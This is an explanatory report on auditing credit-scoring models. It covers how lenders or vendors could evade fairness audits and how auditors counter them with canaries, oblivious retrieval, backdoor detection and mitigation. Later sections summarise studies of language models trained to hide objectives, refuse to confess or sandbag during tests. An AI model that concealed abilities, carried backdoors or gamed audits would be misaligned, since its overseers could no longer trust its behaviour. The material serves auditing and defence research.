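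1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

With five canaries, q = 0.8 and two changed answers among 400, this comes to 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Fifty canaries would raise it to only about 18%. If the lender has to change six answers, it is about 6% with five canaries and 45% with fifty.

Enlarging the audit doesn't help unless the auditor also adds canaries. With 4,000 balanced applications instead of 400, the lender has to change 20 answers instead of 2 to hide one percentage point, but the share changed is the same, so each canary is as likely to hit a changed answer as before.

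The formula also treats a mismatch as proof of manipulation, but whether it is depends on where the known answer came from. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting known answers from people hired to label the cases or from the company's own public service. If the auditor knows what the lender told an applicant, a different answer in the audit is hard to explain away. If the auditor knows only whether a borrower eventually repaid, a mismatch may be one of the mistakes that every honest model makes.

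### Prior knowledge of the right answers

Knowing the right answers can still help, because a lender that changes its answers to close a gap will usually get more of them wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied how much an auditor can learn from these errors. In their test, the auditor submits cases whose correct answers it knows and counts how many the lender gets wrong. If there are more errors than an unmanipulated model would plausibly make, the auditor concludes that the lender has manipulated its answers.

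The auditor has to keep the cases secret. If it uses one of the many public datasets that list past borrowers and whether they repaid, a lender that knows the dataset and roughly how many errors the auditor will tolerate can work out which sets of answers would look both accurate enough and fair, and then give one of them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company can always do this if it knows which models the auditor would find plausible. At least one of those models must be fair, since otherwise the auditor could have declared the company unfair without asking it anything.

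With a secret dataset, the company has to guess. Its best strategy is to start from its real answers and change as few as it can to make them fair. Whether the auditor notices depends largely on two quantities:

- how far the correct answers are from being fair themselves, meaning how many of them someone would have to change to close the gap between the groups
- how many errors the auditor tolerates before raising the alarm.

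The test cannot detect a company that manipulates its answers in this way if the correct answers already show no gap. Detection is certain if the two quantities are equal, and between these extremes the chance depends on their ratio and the number of queries. The proof assumes that an honest company would never exceed the tolerated number of errors, and that all models within this limit are equally likely. The second assumption replaces knowledge that auditors seldom have.

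In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a simulated dishonest company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which in almost every case was the model's whole gap. Some models used US census records from Minnesota to predict whether a person had a job, and the groups were white people and everyone else. Others used photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling, and the groups were men and women. To simulate the company's manipulation, the researchers adapted four published methods for making unfair models fairer.

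They then set the error limit as strictly as they reasonably could, at the error rate of the best model they had trained, and increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000. The gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero for recognising smiles, but in the other three settings a company could still hide some gap however many cases the auditor used. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make similar, small numbers of errors, and extra errors stand out. On harder tasks, the errors of honest models vary more, so extra errors are harder to detect.

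Lending is probably one of the harder tasks. On a widely used set of credit card records, the models that Godinot and colleagues trained were correct about 82% of the time. An honest model with that accuracy would make about 72 errors in 400 answers, and chance would often move this number by eight either way. An auditor could not detect the six changes that hide the example lender's tilt, especially since some of them would happen to correct an error. The auditor also has no correct answers for refused applicants, because they leave no repayment record.

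### Oblivious audits

Godinot and colleagues propose making it impossible for the company to know which answers the auditor reads. They call this an oblivious audit. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large pool of applications.
2. The company runs its model on the whole pool and stores the answers.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the pool, retrieves those answers without revealing which ones they are, and calculates the gap.

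The third step relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading one entry in someone else's database without the owner learning which. For example, a pool might contain four applications with the answers 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means approval. An auditor who wants the third answer writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number. The company can do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers but cannot read them. It multiplies each of its answers by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. The total is an encrypted 0, which is the third answer, and only the auditor can decrypt it. A request for any other answer would have looked the same to the company.

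The company could still cheat by changing its stored answers during the audit. To prevent this, Godinot and colleagues use VeriSimplePIR, a version of the technique in which the company first sends the auditor a commitment. This is a short cryptographic value that fixes all the stored answers, so the auditor can check that every reply came from them. The company doesn't have to change its model, and it reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

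The retrieval is fast. A single retrieval took about 1.1 milliseconds from a 128-kibibyte database, which could hold about a million approvals and refusals at one bit each. At that speed, an auditor could retrieve 6,750 answers in under eight seconds. A retrieval took 0.12 seconds from a 1-gibibyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte one. These times exclude the preparation beforehand and running the model on the pool, but a lender that already scores 100,000 applications a year should be able to do both without difficulty.

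Godinot and colleagues estimated how often an auditor would catch a dishonest company in seven comparisons from three datasets: data on 30,000 credit card clients, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and the HateDay set of social media posts. In each comparison, the company wants to hide half of its model's gap, the auditor reads half of the pool, and each canary goes unrecognised with probability 0.8. In the oblivious audit, the company aims for an 80% chance of passing.

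| Data and groups | True gap (points) | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, oblivious audit | Detection with 50 canaries, ordinary | Detection with 50 canaries, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 2.8 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 4.4 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 0.9 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 2.7 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
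| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

With five canaries, the oblivious audit's detection rate is below 5% in all four credit card comparisons. The gaps and group sizes were measured, but the detection rates were calculated by putting the numbers of changed answers into the canary formula. No experiment tested these rates by having someone act as the dishonest company and try to get past an auditor.

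### Does hiding the questions make cheating easier to detect?

The company changes about four times as many answers in the oblivious audit as in the ordinary one, but the chance of detection only about doubles. With canaries, that chance depends on the share of answers changed. The pool is twice as large as the audit sample, so the company has to change twice as many answers to achieve the same effect, which would not change the share by itself. The share doubles only because Godinot and colleagues assume that the company will erase its whole gap in the oblivious audit but half of it in the ordinary one.

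This assumption comes from their main theorem. The company doesn't know which applications the auditor will read, so it needs a safety margin in case the sample happens to show a larger gap than the pool. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the company to pass with probability 1 − δ:

(true gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the pool

margin = √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ size of the smaller group in the sample)

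The theorem shows only that this many changes are enough to pass, and a company might well pass with fewer, although Godinot and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on the effort of cheating. The margin is also very conservative. For a balanced sample of 400 and a 95% chance of passing, it is about 21 percentage points, more than four times the 5-point tolerance in the earlier example. In all seven comparisons in the table, the margin is larger than the tolerance, so no number of changes could satisfy the formula. Godinot and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the company would remove the gap completely.

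A company with a competent statistician would make fewer changes. In the COMPAS comparison by race, it would need only about 94 changes, rather than 156, for an 80% chance of passing, according to the ordinary formula for sampling error. Fifty canaries would then catch it about 75% of the time, compared with 90% in the table and 68% in the ordinary audit. If the company accepted a 50% chance of passing, it could make about 78 changes, and its risk of detection would be the same as in an ordinary audit.

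In an ordinary audit, a company that knows the questions can make the fewest possible changes and be sure of passing unless a canary exposes it. In an oblivious audit, the company can't tell which answers the auditor will read, so it has to accept either a real risk of failing or a somewhat higher risk of detection. The added risk is larger when the sample is small, because small samples vary more.

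A dishonest lender could also keep a second, fairer model for audits and label the whole pool with it. The auditor would then retrieve answers that the lender had committed to but had never given to applicants. Private information retrieval does not prevent this, and Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a company can still adjust its answers across the pool. Only the canaries can reveal the substitution. If the two models disagree about 5% of applicants, five canaries with q = 0.8 would expose the lender about 18% of the time, and 50 canaries about 87% of the time. The method therefore depends on having many canaries, particularly ones that show what the lender actually decided. A proof that the committed model produced each real decision would remove this dependence.

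### Comparison with decisions that applicants have received

Past applications are a natural source of such canaries. The auditor resubmits applications the lender has already decided and compares the new answers with the old ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, writing about online platforms in general, say it would be ideal to have a company's unmanipulated answers but consider this unrealistic. Such answers may be easier to get for a lender, since it tells each applicant the outcome and the applicant can keep the letter.

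A few old applications scattered among new ones would make poor canaries, because the lender can search its records for the applications it has already decided, repeat its earlier answers for those, and change others. In the canary formula, q would be close to zero. The auditor can avoid this by making up the entire audit from past applications. Every answer the lender gives then has to match a decision that somebody outside the company already knows.

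The auditor will usually get the past decisions from the lender's log, which a dishonest lender could falsify, so the auditor should ask some applicants directly what they were told. Suppose the example lender has biased its model so that it approves 42% of group B, but its log shows 45%. The lender must have recorded 600 refusals as approvals, which is 3% of the group. If 100 randomly chosen applicants from group B report their decisions, the chance that at least one report contradicts the log is about 95%. The lender could instead lower the other group's recorded approval rate by three points, or alter both groups a little, so the auditor should collect 100 replies from each. An auditor needs tens of thousands of applications to detect small gaps, but far fewer replies are enough here because even one false entry is evidence that the log is unreliable.

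Asking applicants listed in the log does not reveal applicants who were left out of it. The lender could raise group B's recorded approval rate from 42% to 45% by deleting about 1,330 of the group's refusals, without falsifying any remaining entry. To detect this, the auditor needs a list of applicants from another source, such as a credit bureau's record of whose files the lender requested.

Some mismatches will be innocent. The lender may have retrained its model since the original decision, the applicant's credit file may have changed, or a human underwriter may have overruled the score. Godinot and colleagues mention a similar problem in a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. The auditor therefore needs the exact inputs and model version used for the original decision, and a record of any human override. If the lender has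 not kept these, it may be able to explain away a discrepancy with a series of plausible excuses, as Volkswagen did when regulators questioned it.

Past decisions also protect against changes after the audit. Active fairness auditing limits how much a model's gap can change later, but only if the company keeps giving the same answers to the audited applications. An auditor can check whether it does by asking new applicants about their decisions every few months.

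### Undeclared test applications

An auditor can also apply as an ordinary customer without disclosing the audit, much as the West Virginia researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads. The Student Borrower Protection Center did roughly this when it compared loan offers on Upstart's public website. If the lender can't tell the test from a real application, it has no way to give the auditor a different answer.

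The law limits who can submit test applications and how. In the United States, it is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision. An outside researcher who invents an applicant with a false income could be breaking that law even without intending to take the money. Using tools that quote a price before a formal application may carry less risk, but a researcher would want legal advice first, and the lender may use a different model for the final decision. A regulator is better placed if the law authorizes it to run such tests, or if the lender consents to unannounced tests at some point during the year.

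Undeclared applications also face practical obstacles. Lenders verify identities and look up credit files, which invented people don't have. Real volunteers have files, but each formal application can slightly lower a volunteer's credit score, and two volunteers are rarely a true matched pair. An auditor may manage a few dozen applications this way, but measuring a five-point gap takes about 1,500 from each group. A few dozen are more useful for checking whether the declared audit gets the same answers. The auditor records the undeclared answers, later submits similar applications in the declared audit, and looks for differences. The later applications should differ from the originals in details that ought not to matter, because otherwise the lender could find the originals in its records.

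Most of these obstacles disappear when the lender checks its own vendor. It already sends the vendor thousands of real applications, and it can mix in test cases that look just like them. These test cases don't deceive a bank, and the lender can also supply credit data if the vendor's model takes it as an input. The lender should keep the cases it used during the trial period and send some of them again, with small changes, after the model goes live. If the vendor has replaced the trial model with one that gives different answers on 2% of such cases, sending 150 of them would reveal the difference about 95% of the time.

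## What does access to the model's code, weights and training data add?

An auditor who holds a copy of the model can run it in private. The lender can't see the test cases, so it can't prepare special answers, and the auditor can easily run millions of them. The auditor can also examine how the model works and, with the code and training data, how the trainer made it. The lender might still hand over a different model from the one it uses.

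### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels of access. Applied to a lender, they look like this:

| Level | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Decisions on submitted applications | Compare approval rates, submit matched pairs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the score behind each decision | Detect effects too small to change a decision |
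| White-box | The weights and everything the model computes on the way to an answer | Search for hidden behaviour directly, and experiment by training the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results, help from its staff | Trace an effect to a choice that somebody made |

White-box access includes the two levels above it, but outside-the-box access is separate. Even a complete set of documents doesn't let an auditor run an application through the model, and an auditor who has only the weights can't see which past loans the trainer left out.

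Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because testing them misses rare failures such as backdoors. Outputs also mix the effects of separate components. A vendor's system may contain a filter that refuses some applications before the model scores them, or a rule that overrides the score afterwards. An outside tester sees only the final decision, but someone who reads the code can find the filter or rule.

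The weights make it much faster to search for an input that flips the decision. The auditor can use them to calculate the gradient, which shows how much the score would change if each input changed slightly, and then follow the gradient towards such an input. For an application with 30 fields, one gradient calculation gives information that would otherwise take at least 30 extra queries.

Others give black-box testing more credit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum an audit needs, because it produces concrete evidence about the system under audit and works however that system is built. That seems right, but the paper also treats the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only if the operator can't recognise the auditor. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, saying there would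 always be better ways to verify performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Auditors from outside the company seldom see more than a model's outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes external researchers as often limited to black-box access, while internal teams may see everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI developers, finds that access to internals, source code and training data is still highly limited and at the developer's discretion. Vendors have a legitimate interest in preventing others from copying their models, but they can protect that interest and still allow inspection. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model, through a controlled interface or in a secure room, but can't take the weights away.

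### What inspectors look for

Much of the evidence on inspection comes from TrojAI, a research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The programme's teams worked mostly with finished models, on the assumption that a buyer often can't see the training data.

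If the auditor has the training data, it is the natural place to look for bias against a group. The auditor can compare the vendor's training file with the lender's own record of who repaid and count, for each group, the loans that are missing or have the wrong outcome. If 4% of group B's repaid loans are missing but only 1% of group A's, the difference needs to be explained.

Records that create a backdoor are harder to find. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which altering 0.005% of the training data was enough to create one. In a file of 500,000 loans, that is 25 records, and an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them. Even then, the record might look normal. Statistical methods that search for small groups of unusual records do better, and Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of these methods as a sign that manipulating a model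 through its training data would probably leave detectable traces.

Auditors can also try to reconstruct the trigger, the change to an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. They start with applications the model rejects and search for one small change that would get nearly all of them approved. In a model without a trigger, a difference of a few cents might get an applicant right at the cut-off approved, but it shouldn't do the same for one with a 40% chance of default. Reese and colleagues judge this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially for larger models, though it takes a lot of computing. Microsoft has built a scanner of this type for language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 altered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but it may miss triggers that vary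 with the context. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

Auditors can also examine what happens inside the model while it processes an input. They can use a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a particular kind of behaviour from the model's internal numbers. In a TrojAI experiment with language models, probes recognised the planted behaviour with an average AUC of 0.998 or 0.865, depending on how the trainer had planted it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which probes scored above 0.99 even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. Such a probe doesn't identify the trigger, but if the lender kept it running, it could flag a bought approval when the application arrives.

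In weight analysis, the auditor calculates statistics of the weights without running the model, such as their average and spread in each layer, and compares them with those of models known to be clean. But weights also vary for innocent reasons. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found that its test wrongly flagged two of six clean language models, both of which had learned in smaller steps than the models used to set the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every altered model in that run.

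With the code and data, the auditor can repeat the training and compare the results. This helps detect a vendor that trained many versions honestly and delivered the most biased one, a possibility that outside testing left open. Suppose the auditor trains 200 new versions, with different random choices each time, and measures the gap in each. An honest vendor's model will have a larger gap than 95% of them only 5% of the time. If the vendor picked the most biased of 20 versions, its model will have a gap that large 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of the time. An auditor who initially put the chance that a vendor was dishonest at 2%, and assumed that every dishonest vendor worked this way, should raise that estimate to about 21% after finding such a gap. In the earlier example, a large gap alone raised it only to about 4%. The vendor's training logs, if complete, might settle the matter by showing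 how many versions it trained.

Retraining the model reproduces any bias already in the data or code, so it can't replace reading them. An auditor without the data can instead train new models to imitate the vendor's model and look for unexpected differences between them and the original. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for an auditor who has little besides the model.

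### Blind tests in TrojAI

For each round of the TrojAI programme, an evaluation team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its partners trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors. They made more than 19,000 models in total. The competing teams received some labelled examples and wrote software to detect the backdoors. The software then checked hidden models on government computers with no internet connection, so nobody could inspect those models by hand. Later rounds sometimes supplied only one clean example and one with a backdoor.

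One team's weight analysis produced these results:

| Task of the inspected models | What they take as input | Labelled examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising malicious PDF files | 135 numbers per file | 120 | 0.99 |
| Recognising malicious Android apps | Yes/no features | 120 | 0.99 |
| Answering questions | Text | 120 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in pictures | Images | 121 | 0.75 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | The first 784 bytes of a session | 48 | 0.72 |

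Here AUC measures how well the detector ranks altered models as more suspicious than clean ones. A score of 0.99 could mean, for example, that the detector flags 95% of altered models and 5% of clean ones. If backdoors are rare, most of the models it flags will be clean. If vendors deliver 1,000 models and 10 have backdoors, it will flag nine or ten of those and about 50 clean ones, so about one flagged model in six will have a backdoor.

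False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Ordinary errors can look like a backdoor, and some clean models had learned shortcuts from their data that an attacker could exploit like a backdoor. The detectors were also very sensitive to details of training, such as how long it lasted, and easily became too specialised for the examples they had learned from.

Detectors could also fail on weaker backdoors. In a round with language models, the four best detectors ranked every altered model above every clean one. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as random guessing. Detectors for question-answering models did much better, typically losing less than 0.05 of AUC. A corrupt vendor might be content with a backdoor that works half the time, so an auditor should test detectors on weak backdoors too.

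The PDF round is the closest to credit scoring because each file became a fixed list of numbers, such as its page count, much as a loan application does. The models were small neural networks with two to seven layers, and the weight analysis took about five seconds per model. A bank could build a similar detector by training a few hundred small credit models, some with backdoors, to use as labelled examples.

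I expect the score of 0.99 to fall in real use, because the bank would have to guess how a dishonest vendor had planted the backdoor. While preparing the Android round, the evaluators tried an existing detection method that scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of planting the backdoor. The triggers in the PDF round also changed features that strongly influenced the model, and a trigger hidden in the last digits of a loan amount might be harder to detect. Many lenders use collections of decision trees, so a detector that relies on the layers of a neural network would have to be redesigned for them. None of these scores measures how well inspection finds bias against a group, for which approval rates and the training data are more useful.

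### Blind tests with language models

Other exercises are more relevant where a language model summarises loan files or drafts credit memos. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, three of four teams found an objective that the trainers had hidden in a model, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners got a much worse result when the other side was trying to mislead the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over five language models. Two concealed their abilities during tests, which resembles audit manipulation, and three were harmless but had odd habits intended to attract suspicion. A team of three or four auditors first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, question the models and probe their internal activity. They classified only one of the five correctly and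 wrongly accused all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly.

Probes of internal activity gave better evidence than questioning in this contest, but the odd habits caused false alarms with both methods. Further training with a single correct example restored the full performance of every model that had been concealing its abilities. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement wasn't proof of concealment. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a success rate, but the contest shows that determined trainers can defeat competent auditors who have the weights.

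Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger experiment with an AI system as the auditor. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of investigations succeeded. The best black-box tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

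Tools that read the model's internals did worse. On the 14 easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, but on the models trained hardest not to confess, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The AI auditor often drew the wrong conclusion from useful evidence or followed false leads. This qualifies Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, which helps only an auditor who can interpret what it reveals. The AI auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger models may well use the same tools better.

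One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from one company while treating everybody else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this, and no internal tool helped. The AI auditor found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, on two versions of the model, by making the model write messages as if it were the user. The model produced users who claimed to work for the favoured company, and the auditor then checked how it treated them. A lender could try the same technique on a memo-writing model to see whether it invents applicants from a particular broker or district. The vendor would have to permit this kind of query, which an ordinary chat service may not.

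All 56 models had something to hide, so the experiment didn't measure how often the AI auditor would accuse an innocent one.

### The limit on detection

Even an auditor with full access and plenty of time can't always detect manipulation. In their 2022 proof, Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as undetectable if the auditor must fail a test for it. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short version of the definition.

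Imagine a referee who secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly, and on tails, trains one with a backdoor. The auditor receives the model, its weights and the training data, runs any analysis that is computationally feasible, and declares the model altered or honest. The auditor's advantage is

|P(declares "altered" when it is altered) − P(declares "altered" when it is honest)|

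A detector that flags 95% of altered models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.90. An auditor who guesses, or who always declares "altered", has an advantage of zero. The backdoor is undetectable if every feasible analysis has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the size n of the problem grows.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can give any model a backdoor that is undetectable to an auditor who sees only its outputs. Choi and Wu note that this general result fails against somebody who reads the weights, which is a good reason to demand the weights. For auditors who have both the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues' proof covers two kinds of neural network with a single hidden layer, both of which rely on randomly generated features. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep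 Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for a class of deeper networks.

The 2022 proof assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Cryptographers rely on such assumptions to protect communications, so an auditor can't expect to get around them. Where the proof applies, no feasible analysis of the model and its training data can detect the manipulation. This includes retraining and methods not yet invented.

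The proof doesn't show that every model has a backdoor, or that anyone has ever planted one of this kind in a lender's model. It also doesn't show that all backdoors are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many. It doesn't cover scorecards or decision trees, although that alone doesn't make them safe. It describes what happens as models grow, but doesn't establish how large a particular credit model would have to be for the result to apply.

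In the proof, the auditor examines the model and the training data but not the people involved. A vendor that sells approvals has to find customers, take their money and tell them what to change. Emails, payments or a dissatisfied employee can expose the scheme even if the weights can't. If an inspection finds no backdoor, the auditor should therefore report which methods it used and which kinds of backdoor they would probably have found, rather than certify that the model has none. A lender can also try to remove hidden influence without first finding it, or ask the vendor to prove how it trained the model.

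### Models simple enough to read

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using a model that a person can read in full. One is a scorecard, which gives points for each fact about the applicant, such as 15 points for five years in the same job. The lender approves anyone whose total is high enough. Another is a short list of rules applied in order, such as refusing anyone with more than two missed payments in the past year.

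Suppose a scorecard has ten factors, each divided into five bands. The auditor has only 50 numbers to read, and a computer can check all 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) kinds of applicant that the scorecard can distinguish. That is too few for the scorecard to recognise a 128-bit secret, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The auditor must also read the program that sorts applications into bands, because hidden behaviour could be there instead.

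TrojAI's results give some support for using small models in general. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors tended to be harder to detect in larger models, and that large networks doing simple tasks had the most room to conceal them. They caution that comparisons between different kinds of network are imperfect. Still, predicting default from 30 fields is fairly simple, so a lender that wants a neural network has reason to ask for a small one.

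Readable models can still discriminate, because postcodes or combinations of harmless-looking factors can stand in for race. Alcarva's logistic regression produced a large gap without using sensitive attributes. Anyone can see the points such a model assigns, but not why the trainer chose them.

This access lets an auditor ask precise questions. Because a scorecard adds up points for each factor, the difference between two groups' average scores is the sum of the differences in their average points for each factor. If group A averages 62 points and group B 57, the auditor might find that postcode accounts for three of the five points. The auditor can then recalculate the postcode points from the lender's own repayment records. If the records support a deduction of 8 points and the vendor's scorecard deducts 20, the auditor can ask the vendor to explain the 12-point gap.

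Logistic regression, the usual basis for a scorecard, can be considerably less accurate than a neural network. On Alcarva's data, its AUC was 0.734, compared with 0.792 for the neural network. Suppose a lender used each model to approve the safest 49% of a similar population, in which 15.2% would default. If the scores of defaulters and of other borrowers follow bell curves of equal width, about 6.7% of the approved borrowers would default under logistic regression and 4.7% under the neural network. On 49,000 loans, that is about 950 extra defaults a year, far more than the 50 that bought approvals could cause at the example lender.

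Alcarva's data come from a single lender, and the difference in accuracy may be much smaller at other lenders or with a carefully built scorecard. A lender can measure the difference by building a scorecard from its own past loans and testing both the scorecard and the vendor's model on held-out data. If the vendor's model is only slightly more accurate, the scorecard is probably the better choice.

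## Can hidden influence be removed without being found?

A lender that can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to use the model in a way that stops the backdoor from working. The cryptographer Or Zamir compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into methods with proofs. In the simplest, the lender runs the model on random applicants instead of the real one, then works out the real applicant's score from the results. A backdoor affects only rare inputs, so random applicants almost never set it off.

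### A program that adds wrongly

Their warm-up example is a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. The numbers run from 0 to some limit and then start again. If the limit is 99, for instance, 60 + 50 gives 10. Suppose a user needs 37 + 45, and this happens to be one of the sums the program gets wrong. The user picks a random number, say 81, and asks three other questions:

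1. 37 + 81, which gives 18
2. 45 − 81, which gives 64
3. 18 + 64, which gives 82, the right answer.

The 81 cancels out. The chance that all three answers are right is about 0.85³, or 61%. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, which is right about 99% of the time after 101 repeats.

This example is easier than the real problem because its errors are random. The first question always contains 37, so someone who could choose the errors could make the program fail on every sum that starts with 37. No number of repeats would help. Against a dishonest trainer, each question has to look like a random draw from all possible inputs.

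### A small credit score

Suppose the correct credit score is 300, plus 4 points for each $1,000 of income, minus 10 points for each $1,000 of debt. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $12,000 should score 340. But this applicant has bought an approval, and the vendor's model would give the application 600. The lender knows neither the formula nor the secret. It asks the model about two random applicants whose figures lie on a straight line with the real one's:

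| | Income | Debts | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicant | $40,000 | $12,000 | (not requested) |
| First random applicant | $60,000 | $8,000 | 460 |
| Second random applicant | $70,000 | $6,000 | 520 |

Between the two random applicants, income rises by $10,000, debts fall by $2,000 and the score rises by 60. The real applicant is two such steps below the first random one, so we can calculate, without using the 600, that the score should be 460 − 2 × 60, or 340.

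The second applicant must, taken by itself, be as random as the first, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a rule for picking such a point on the line. A trainer can then spoil the result only by giving bad answers to a noticeable share of all applicants. The lender repeats the procedure with new lines and takes the median, so that a minority of wild answers does not distort the result.

The method magnifies small errors. If the 460 were 5 points too high and the 520 were 5 points too low, the result would be 365, which is 25 points off. Using more fields magnifies the errors further.

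### Secure mitigation

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call such a procedure a mitigator. It is secure if it meets two conditions for every sufficiently accurate model that a vendor might deliver:

- the output is essentially the same as a clean output that depends on the applicant population and not on the vendor's model
- the output is itself accurate.

The lender can check the vendor's accuracy on held-out data, so it doesn't have to assume that the vendor is honest, but it does have to assume something about how applications relate to outcomes. In the strict sense, "essentially the same" means that no test could tell the two outputs apart with more than a negligible advantage. For numerical scores, it can also mean something looser, that the cleaned score is almost certain to be within a fixed distance of the clean one, whoever the applicant is.

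A global mitigator produces a whole clean model. A local mitigator produces a clean answer for one applicant at a time, as in the credit score example, and can require far fewer resources. Both need only black-box access. The resources they require matter because a lender with enough data could always ignore the vendor's model and train its own.

| True relationship | Output | Cost of mitigation | Cost of training afresh |
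|---|---|---|---|
| Close to linear | One score at a time | No repayment records; the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of fields | Records at least in proportion to the number of fields |
| Close to a polynomial of degree d | One score at a time | No repayment records; queries in proportion to d | Records that grow like the number of fields raised to a power proportional to d |
| Close to a shallow decision tree on yes/no fields | A whole model | Some records; computing time that grows moderately with the number of fields | No known method is as fast, and researchers conjecture that none exists |

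The method for shallow trees instead uses the fact that any decision rule on yes/no fields is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each determined by whether an even or odd number of certain fields are "yes". In a shallow tree, every pattern that matters has a fairly large weight, so an accurate model must contain all of them, whether or not someone has tampered with it. The mitigator queries the vendor's model to find these patterns, then calculates their weights from the lender's own records. The vendor contributes only the list of patterns, which would have been the same if the vendor were honest.

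No method of this kind can work for all data. If the relationship between applications and outcomes has no structure, knowing one applicant's outcome doesn't help predict another's. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that mitigation then takes at least as many resources as training a new model.

### Do loan files meet the assumptions?

The theorems assume that applicants are spread evenly over all possible combinations of traits, but real applicants are not. Random queries would include 19-year-olds with 30 years in the same job. The vendor's model was not trained on such people, and its accuracy on held-out loans is weak evidence of how it would score them.

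The theorems also require far more accuracy than real credit models achieve. With 30 fields, the basic linear theorem guarantees a cleaned score within 30 points only if the vendor's model is within 0.05 points of the true value for 99% of applicants. For a tree that checks up to five of 32 yes/no fields per applicant, the theorem requires the vendor's model to be wrong for at most one applicant in 37,000. The credit card models described earlier were wrong about 18% of the time.

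A second linear method tolerates random noise in the outcomes and magnifies errors much less, but it needs some repayment records. It also assumes that the noise is independent of the applicant, which doesn't fit a binary outcome like default. The true relationship may not be linear either, as the neural network's advantage in Alcarva's data suggests.

Where the linear assumption holds, a lender has little need of the method, because it can use a few thousand past loans to fit its own linear model with 30 fields and then discard the vendor's. A college that ranks applicants by a weighted sum of grades and test scores also has little need of it. But a college that wants to predict what experienced readers would think of an essay has no reason to expect a linear or polynomial relationship.

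Even when every assumption holds, the basic linear method guarantees only that the cleaned score is within some margin of the correct one, and the trainer can choose where in that margin it falls. If the margin is one percentage point of default risk and the lender's cut-off is 8%, the trainer can still decide the outcome for applicants whose true risk is between 7% and 9%. The second method prevents the trainer from pushing anyone's score up or down on average.

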